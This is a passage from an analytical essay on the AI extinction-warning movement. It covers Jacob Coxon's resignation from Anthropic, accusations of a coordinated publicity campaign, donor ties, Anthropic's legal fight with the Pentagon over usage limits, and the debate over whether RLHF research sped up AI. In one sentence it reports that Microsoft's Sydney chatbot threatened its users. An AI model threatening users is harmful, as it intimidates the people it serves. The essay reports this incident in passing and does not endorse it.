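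In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in places where people used social media heavily. The link weakened or vanished during local internet or Facebook outages. Because the outages had nothing to do with attitudes toward refugees, this is fairly good evidence that the posts caused some of the attacks.

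Neither study examines a prediction that everyone will die, and refugees are a much easier target than a guarded technology company. The American anti-abortion movement may be a closer comparison, since it tells its supporters that clinics kill innocent people. Tens of millions of Americans share its view, and since 1993 extremists have murdered at least eleven people at clinics or because of their ties to one. Any one believer is therefore extremely unlikely to kill, but a movement with enough believers can still expect some killings, even when its leaders condemn violence.

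Extinction warnings seem likely to raise the risk of violence somewhat, mostly through a few people who were already aggressive or unwell. No one knows by how much, but it probably depends on how campaigners word the warning. Warnings that call executives murderers give people a target, unlike those that explain why every lab faces the same pressures. Despair may also matter, because a frightened reader could take MIRI's pessimism about its own efforts to mean that lawful action is pointless. A campaign that asks the same reader to call a senator or join a peaceful march at least offers something else to do.

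## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the charge of a coordinated campaign

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. The posts brought the warning about extinction to its largest audience. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that he had spent three years doing this research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said both were racing to build AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives".

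Coxon was a little kinder to Anthropic. He wrote that its staff understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He also said that executives at the labs chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that he never told people what to do about this. That isn't quite fair, because his sixth post said the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

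People soon called Coxon a whistleblower, but he didn't reveal any particular misconduct. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that it would, because he believed a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His charge of irresponsibility was therefore about Anthropic's decision to race at all.

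Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, places the resignation that evening, Pacific time, and Huamani (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, also gives Tuesday. Harici, a Turkish news site, reproduces the first post with the date 9 September, but Turkey is ten hours ahead of California, so it was already Wednesday there. Ough's article for UnHerd gives Monday, which seems to be a mistake.

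### "Jacob is correct here"

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the rest of his reply, reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

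Many readers merged two different forecasts. Coxon had said that people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, or about 2030, and he gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability of 10%, but for a period that runs to about 2036. He also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. His 10% is a personal estimate that nobody can check, though it is remarkable for someone in his job to say this about his employer's product.

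By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar message, had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. The blogger paddo thinks Coxon's post spread further because senior people replied to it, whereas they had stayed silent about earlier resignations. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei had written in an essay published the day before that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

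Politicians reacted almost as fast. More than two dozen members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Bernie Sanders, who had announced his bill to ban superintelligence five days before the resignation, cited Coxon in support of it. The Republican senator Ted Cruz said on television that he had read the whole thread and that AI posed a "catastrophic risk", according to AInauten's *Lawmakers blast AI companies after researcher warns of human extinction by 2030*.

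In Britain, Andy Burnham said at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September that AI posed "risks to national security". In its fuller response, reported in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, the government mostly defended what Britain was already doing. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that no country could tackle the risks alone, and the government pointed out that its AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

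### Thayer's accusation

Parker Thayer, an investigative researcher at the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that tracks political donors, called the thread the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". According to Ough, Thayer's evidence was that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had promoted the posts in the first few minutes, when X's algorithm selects what to show people. Thayer said the accounts' owners belonged to funding networks that overlapped with the labs' own. He also thought it "fortuitous" that the warning came so soon after Sanders's bill.

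Elon Musk agreed, writing that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid over a long time and that Coxon was "just the match that lit the fire". Musk owns a lab that competes with both companies Coxon accused. He had also been warning about AI in public since 2014, so any groundwork would include his own warnings.

Somebody did organise the publicity. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. To paddo, this looks like the kind of press embargo that people often arrange when they leave a company with something to say, in which journalists and allies see a story early and agree to wait before publishing or posting about it.

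Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any outside organisation, but Pirate Wires later reported that a publicity firm was booking his interviews, according to a summary of the story reposted in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026). Its sources named the firm as DEY., which represents many prominent AI safety figures. One source said the firm had booked Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in advance for interviews that coincided with the resignation. The sources are anonymous and Pirate Wires is unsympathetic to the movement. If the sources are right, though, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, and at least some people close to MIRI knew about the resignation beforehand.

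That would still fall far short of Thayer's theory. A publicist could get Coxon onto television but couldn't easily get the alignment lead of his former company to announce a 10% chance of extinction, and no one has produced evidence that Hubinger or Marks spoke at anybody's request. Organisation also doesn't explain the size of the audience well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar warnings since 2023. The same movement could have promoted those, but none reached nearly as large an audience.

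The AI newsletter Interconnects has a simpler explanation, that Coxon "stumbled into this new powder keg". People outside the industry had become uneasy over the summer. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. Even if the launch was planned, its result could easily have been unintended.

The timing of Sanders's bill is weak evidence for the same reason. The State of AI, another newsletter, pointed out that Anthropic was about to publish the prospectus for its stock market listing, with midterm elections due on 3 November. So many events were close together that almost any date for the bill would have seemed to suit someone's interests.

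### Coxon's past and the donors' shares

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI and wants to build AGI, looks into Coxon's past. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received effective altruist money. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of tax filings, he won a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point", because the records no longer seem to be public. He concludes that Coxon feared AI before working on it and joined the labs to change them.

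The first half of that claim is plausible, and it matters because many people took Coxon for an ordinary engineer frightened by his work. His earlier ties make his fear less independent of the movement than it looked. The second half fits his career badly. He spent three years working to make the labs' models more capable, which would be an odd job for someone sent to restrain the labs. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fear is sincere.

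By his own account, Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares, leaving after four months at the company and two months before any would have vested. Another report says he joined only in July, which would mean he stayed about two months. He still owns OpenAI shares, which give him a financial interest, but he had accused OpenAI too.

Other writers have extended the argument about money to the whole movement. Crozier (2026) made the case in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the Washington Examiner nine days after the resignation. Wang (2026), in the Stanford Review investigation *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, describes a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, working through political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. The largest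 figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the political advocacy group Bull Moose Project on effective altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic. Of the $43 billion, these people had spent $5.9 billion. They have promised the other $37.8 billion, about 86% of the total, and its value depends largely on Anthropic's share price.

Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn partly finances, support many of the groups that warn about AI, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Readers should know about these ties, because donors like these decide which organisations exist and which questions researchers can afford to study. But when a few donors pay for much of a small field, almost any two people in it will have a funder in common. Thayer would have found the same overlap if nobody had coordinated anything, so it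 is very weak evidence of coordination. Duncan (2026) comes to a similar view in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long and hostile history of the rationalists, describing them as "a social scene" of friends, lovers and funders, "not a secret society coordinating over dinner".

It is also hard to see how the donors would profit from what Coxon asked for. Anthropic's share price depends on models it hasn't built yet, so a ban on improving models would hurt its shareholders badly. It would also give competitors who ignored the ban time to catch up. A licensing system that Anthropic can afford and a new company can't might help those shareholders. Donors seeking profit would therefore tend to support moderate regulation and oppose a halt, a position much closer to Amodei's essay than to Coxon's thread. Tallinn has gone against his own interest, since the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded,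 wants superintelligence prohibited.

Some effective altruists have nearly the opposite worry. They expect Anthropic's staff and founders to become the movement's biggest donors, and to favour groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's business. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely channel for much of the new money. Groups that want Anthropic to stop, such as PauseAI, would then find it harder to raise funds, even if nobody gave an order to exclude them. Coefficient's chief executive told Semafor that you don't necessarily want companies "regulating themselves". How far Coefficient applies that view to the company its donors own will become clear from its grants over the next few years.

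### Fear as a route to regulation

Thayer's theory is a new version of the charge of regulatory capture. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (October 2023) made that charge from the left. It drew on reporting that Open Philanthropy had funded AI policy staff in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service and had given tens of millions of dollars to researchers at think tanks such as RAND and CSET.

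Two years later David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex" from the right. He claimed that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, citing a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans (Fortune, 2025). But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a government priority, so the gap doesn't show what effect the donations had.

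The documented publicity spending is fairly small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found in April that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make videos and other content about AI safety, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. That is $1.2 million a year, about a hundredth of what the industry's political committee Leading the Future raised in 2025. The figure understates the movement's total, because the institute has other programmes and other donors also fund publicity. Still, it makes it harder to believe that one side's money decided the debate.

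Leading the Future is itself a problem for the capture theory, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch it. If OpenAI were spreading fear to get itself regulated, its president would be paying to defeat the plan. Obsolete quotes OpenAI staff who insist that the committee doesn't speak for the company, including one who says the two hold "entirely opposite views on certain issues". So the company may want some regulation while its president personally funds the other side, which looks more like an industry without an agreed position than a scheme.

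There is better evidence that the fear is sincere. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Axios journalists who covered Hubinger's reply had been talking with dozens of people inside the labs for months and found them increasingly "spooked".

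But sincere fear doesn't rule out regulatory capture. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two sets of supporters, Baptists who disapproved of drink and bootleggers who sold it illegally. The bootleggers made money even though the Baptists were sincere. The same could happen with AI. One way to check is to read the rules that come out of the alarm and ask who can afford to comply with them, and the motives of a 27-year-old researcher hardly matter for that.

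### Whether to work at a lab

Coxon's resignation also reopened an argument within the community about whether people who fear AI should work at the companies building it. 80,000 Hours had for years sent such people to those companies, and Goertzel, who dislikes nearly everything else about the movement, says this "isn't a stupid idea, really". When Coxon announced his departure, he urged other researchers to think twice about what they were doing.

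On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, went further in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio had signed both of the Future of Life Institute's public statements and runs LawZero, a nonprofit he set up in 2025 to do safety research outside the big companies. He had already made the choice he was recommending, and could suggest LawZero to people who left.

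By then David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's departure is in one way better evidence against working from inside than Coxon's, because Robinson held the kind of job that 80,000 Hours had in mind, while Coxon's job was to make models more capable, not to restrain the company.

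People who stay often say that somebody less careful would take their job if they left. Marks makes a similar argument about whole companies, saying in a Common Dreams article that developers carry on because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals. But if a company can easily replace an employee with someone just as good, that employee's leaving won't slow it down, and their staying doesn't achieve much either. The value of staying depends on how differently the replacement would behave. Another pretraining researcher would probably behave much as Coxon did, so he gave up little influence by leaving and gained the freedom to speak, whereas the next head of alignment science might behave very differently from Hubinger.

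The best argument for staying is that employees can confirm warnings like Coxon's. His thread alarmed people largely because employees with senior safety jobs confirmed it the same night. If everyone who shared his fears had followed Bengio's advice a year earlier, only the press office and employees who thought he was wrong would have been left to comment. Staff who stay can also do alignment work with models that outsiders can't see. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to quit together to bring Altman back. Only current employees could make a similar threat over a dangerous model, and it would be powerful.

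But they have never made it. The July petition's signatories addressed their demand to the government and didn't promise to stop work if it did nothing. Hubinger says his company isn't clearly on track to solve the problem, but he continues to work there. He may well be doing more good than he could elsewhere, but it is hard to say what evidence would persuade someone in his position to leave. People who intend to work from inside a company should decide before their shares vest what evidence would make them leave.

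People also move from government to AI labs. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's AI plan, announced that he would step down as chair of a public research agency after taking a full-time job at Anthropic. MPs had complained of a possible conflict of interest.

In October Anthropic tried an option between working at a lab and resigning, giving six people from the evaluator METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can request narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. The evaluators see much of what employees see without owning Anthropic shares. Unlike employees, though, they can't refuse to build something, and they have access only because Anthropic allows it.

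### The stock market's answer

If the warnings had seriously damaged Anthropic, its stock market listing should have suffered. Weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public, an employee had accused it of gambling with human lives, and its chief executive had mostly agreed. Investors had to judge the alarm for themselves, although the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed it as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

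Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the biggest initial offering ever. The share price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Over the next two weeks, it fell below the offering price and then climbed to about 45% above it.

This is good evidence that the warnings didn't cut Anthropic off from capital, but it can't show that they did no financial harm. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and before the listing bankers had talked of as much as $2 trillion. Some of that gap might reflect fear of regulation, but bankers' early figures are often optimistic. Quarterly results published on 2 November had also shown slower growth and an operating loss, which the company blamed mainly on expensive computing contracts. The listing came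 a couple of weeks later than planned, though the delay may have had nothing to do with Coxon.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion, and investors had little need of warnings about extinction to find that attractive. The same first-day price is therefore weak evidence that fear works as advertising for the labs, though people who believe the labs use it that way could cite it. The labs' clearest losses were people, including Coxon and Robinson. By early December, neither company had stopped training models and Congress had not passed Sanders's ban.

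## Anthropic's conflict with the US government

Six months before Coxon resigned, the US government tried to stop all of its military's suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic. The dispute was over two limits in a contract, neither related to extinction, but the official who announced the ban blamed "effective altruism".

### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in detail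 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found no sign that the Pentagon had considered Anthropic a security risk before the disagreement became public.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no human involved. On surveillance, he argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed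 picture of anyone's life, so limiting Claude to lawful uses would not have prevented the surveillance that worried him.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

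Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American firm.

### What officials said about ideology

Hegseth wrote that Anthropic and Amodei were "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and had tried to "strong-arm the United States military into submission". He accused them of "corporate virtue-signaling that places Silicon Valley ideology above American lives" and mocked the company's "defective altruism".

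In his post, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs", but he didn't mention the movement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's top official for research and technology, had already called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex". In September, Michael would dismiss the extinction warnings as a "doom loop". But according to Lin, Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation was about Anthropic's contract terms, its behaviour in negotiations and its statements to the press.

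The conflict therefore has a real but weak link to the community's ideas. Hegseth used the movement's name to insult Anthropic, which some of the movement's richest donors had helped to fund. Neither he nor Trump mentioned superintelligence, extinction or a pause. People with no interest in any of these also opposed the designation. The American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic moral theologians and retired senior military officers were among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic in its appeal. The campaigners most worried about extinction want Anthropic to stop building advanced models for anyone.

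Some officials already resented Anthropic's views on AI risk. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company supported AI regulation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of that message and said it didn't reflect his considered views. This resentment may have made officials readier to punish Anthropic, but the company would have had no deadline to miss if it had accepted the clause.

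The community's main contribution probably came earlier, when it helped create a lab whose founders wanted strict controls on AI. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". So the lab got into danger through its own commitments rather than through anyone's campaign against AI.

Effective altruists had mixed reactions to being named. In the EA Forum thread *Department of War*, one wrote that they had never been prouder to belong to the movement. Another thought the movement already had a public relations problem with half of American politics and was about to make it worse. A third reminded the others that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons only because the technology wasn't ready.

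### How far the ban reached

The government took four separate measures, which press reports often ran together. Two were designations under different laws, both dated 3 March.

| Measure | What it prohibited | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | Any federal use of Anthropic's products | A California court blocked agencies from enforcing it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between Anthropic and a military supplier | The same court struck it down |
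| Designation under a 2010 law | Supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | The same court struck it down |
| Designation under a 2018 law | Supplying the Pentagon's information systems, directly or through contractors | An appeals court in Washington upheld it |

Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially the most damaging. Amazon and Google had invested billions in Anthropic, and both sell computing services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic immediately replied that Hegseth had no legal power to impose this, and that a designation could affect only a contractor's work for the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the order.

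But customers couldn't be sure of that in March. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Several law firms suggested that defence contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

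### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because appeals under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the court accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" but thought the financial harm "relatively contained" and gave more weight to the military's needs.

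On 27 August Lin ruled that the measures before her were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She relied largely on evidence from the officials. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." In April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a sincere fear of sabotage.

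The government's technical case had also weakened. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. The government didn't dispute this and turned to the risk that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust the company.

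The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

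Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The 2010 law is about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" one, which is easier to extend to an American company that trains a model to refuse certain requests. The government relied on such differences in September when it argued that Lin's ruling didn't help Anthropic in the appeal, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

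The wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about motive, because the same officials made both designations on the same day. The two courts also drew different conclusions from similar incidents. Lin described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and got the problem fixed. In a conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These incidents seem weak grounds for expecting sabotage, though they give an army better reason to worry that a model might refuse an order at a bad moment. That worry is reasonable, but Lin's order left the Pentagon free to buy a different model.

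On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November, so the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law still stood.

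### What it cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

In November, Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's actual revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, about 47% more than in the second, which was about 144% above the first. Those figures imply roughly $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $4.7 billion for the first, or about $33 billion over nine months. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be about $50 billion. A loss of, say, $4 billion would be about 8% of that, which would be serious but far from enough to put the company out of business.

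The government cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that the designation hadn't harmed the company's reputation. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures in her case after less than a month. She was right about those measures, since nobody knows what customers would have done if Hegseth's order to contractors had lasted all year.

But no court suspended the designation under the 2018 law, so the revenue figures are some evidence of its effect. Anthropic more than doubled its revenue in the first full quarter after the Pentagon excluded it, and investors later bought its shares with that exclusion still in force. Revenue might have grown even faster without the exclusion. Even so, the appeals court's April description of the financial harm as "relatively contained" has held up well. The original Pentagon agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter on average,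 or about 0.15% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

### Whether the commitments were to blame

One reading of the conflict is that safety commitments make a lab politically vulnerable. Hegseth had other suppliers who didn't ask for limits, and a lab that accepted his clause would have avoided the dispute. Joel Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) defends the Pentagon's position. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed his own brief supporting the government in the appeal. (He is not the Parker Thayer who accused Coxon of taking part in a publicity operation.) He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of something the armed forces depend on.

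In the appeals ruling, Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a written statement of the values the model should act on, and then found that the company's restrictions supported the Pentagon's decision. A safety team sees such training as a way to make a model more trustworthy, but it may lead a general to doubt that the model will follow orders. Other labs also train their models to refuse some requests, so officials could use the same reasoning against them.

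The other reading is that the state punished a lawful refusal. National Review, a conservative magazine, argued that Hegseth could have just cancelled the $200 million contract and found another supplier. The Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI almost immediately, and according to the magazine, that deal included the same safeguards that had caused the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. Amodei disagreed, and in his leaked message he called OpenAI's version "safety theater". Either way, the Pentagon already had a replacement and didn't need to threaten Anthropic's other customers to get one.

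The second reading explains more of the danger. Anthropic's refusal put a small contract at risk, and the company had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The threat of losing billions came from measures that went far beyond that contract, and the government has stopped defending the most extreme of them. Still, a lab can't choose which officials it deals with, and one that keeps firm limits has to expect some of them to retaliate.

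OpenAI's deal also complicates the case for making AI safer from inside a leading lab. A participant in the EA Forum thread recalled a friend defending Anthropic as "leading from the front" on ethics. The participant argued that if the customer moves to a rival with weaker limits, the careful lab has only pushed the technology forward. But Anthropic's refusal did make the two uses a national issue. By late July Congress was considering a defence bill that would forbid the Pentagon to designate an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

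## Arguments over whether warning about AI lowers or raises the danger

Anyone who warns that AI could kill everyone is also telling people that it will be enormously powerful, and some of them will want to own it. Critics argue that the extinction campaign has drawn money and talented people into the industry this way. This did happen in a few important cases, since fear of AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But critics also make the broader claim that the warnings excite investors in general.

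*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush to build more such systems then made people worry about extinction. The dates support this. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Microsoft announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the open letter calling for a pause. An investor who had tried ChatGPT didn't need a warning about superintelligence to see that it might make money. The advertising argument is much stronger for 2010, when DeepMind was looking for its first investor.

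### When each lab thinks it is the safer one

Warnings can also give a company a respectable reason to race. Suppose two labs each think their own AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and their rival's has a 30% chance. If neither hurries, they are equally likely to finish first, so each puts the overall risk at 20%. A lab that hurries alone will certainly finish first, but hurrying adds 5 percentage points to the risk from its AI. By its own estimate, this still cuts the overall risk from 20% to 15%, so it hurries. The other lab reasons the same way. With both hurrying, they are again equally likely to finish first, and each now puts the overall risk at 25%.

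The numbers are invented, but Coxon described much the same reasoning at Anthropic. A company that saw AI as an ordinary product wouldn't think like this, though it might race just as hard for profit. Google, Microsoft and Baidu didn't need that motive to bid for Hinton's team in 2012. The community probably gave some labs an extra motive in a race that would have happened anyway, and made it easier for worried people to take part with a clear conscience.

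### The dispute over human feedback

Safety research can also speed up AI development by improving AI products. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used this method to turn a model that predicted text into ChatGPT.

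Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI involved people judging its actions. He wanted a basic version working before he tried harder ones, such as having AI help people judge work they couldn't assess alone. A test on language models in 2017 looked unpromising. His colleagues finished their first full language-model project in 2019, and a follow-up made the method look ready for use in products.

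In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended his work on human feedback in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered to them, and that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He "wildly" guessed that this work and his work on early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also thought holding back useful methods could backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly.

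One critic commenting on the post thought that human feedback explained most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic judged that the effect on AI capabilities equaled that of $10 billion in extra research investment. No other leading lab had built a similar training system since GPT-3 came out, except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The critic took this as a sign that nobody else had been about to build one.

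OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3 trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with full human feedback. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later version was only modestly better, and he thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could use it and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for threatening its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and if they were right, human feedback might be what makes a chatbot safe enough to sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without human feedback didn't.

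When Christiano and the critic compared assumptions, their disagreement turned out to be smaller than it had sounded. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money was aimed more directly at AGI. By comparison, the founding of the labs may have brought powerful AI forward by a few years.

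Someone else in the thread argued that Christiano's work on human feedback achieved nothing for safety if companies would have developed the method anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that nearly all research matters by making things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but making things happen sooner can also do harm. He assumed that an early start gave safety researchers several extra years and gave companies very little, because companies would have caught up by the time the method was worth money. ChatGPT casts doubt on that assumption, because the method became commercially valuable while most of OpenAI's competitors still had nothing like ChatGPT.

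He also conceded that the bigger argument against people like him was that safety-minded researchers had helped to train large language models at all, as Amodei did with GPT-3.

### How far safety scores follow capability

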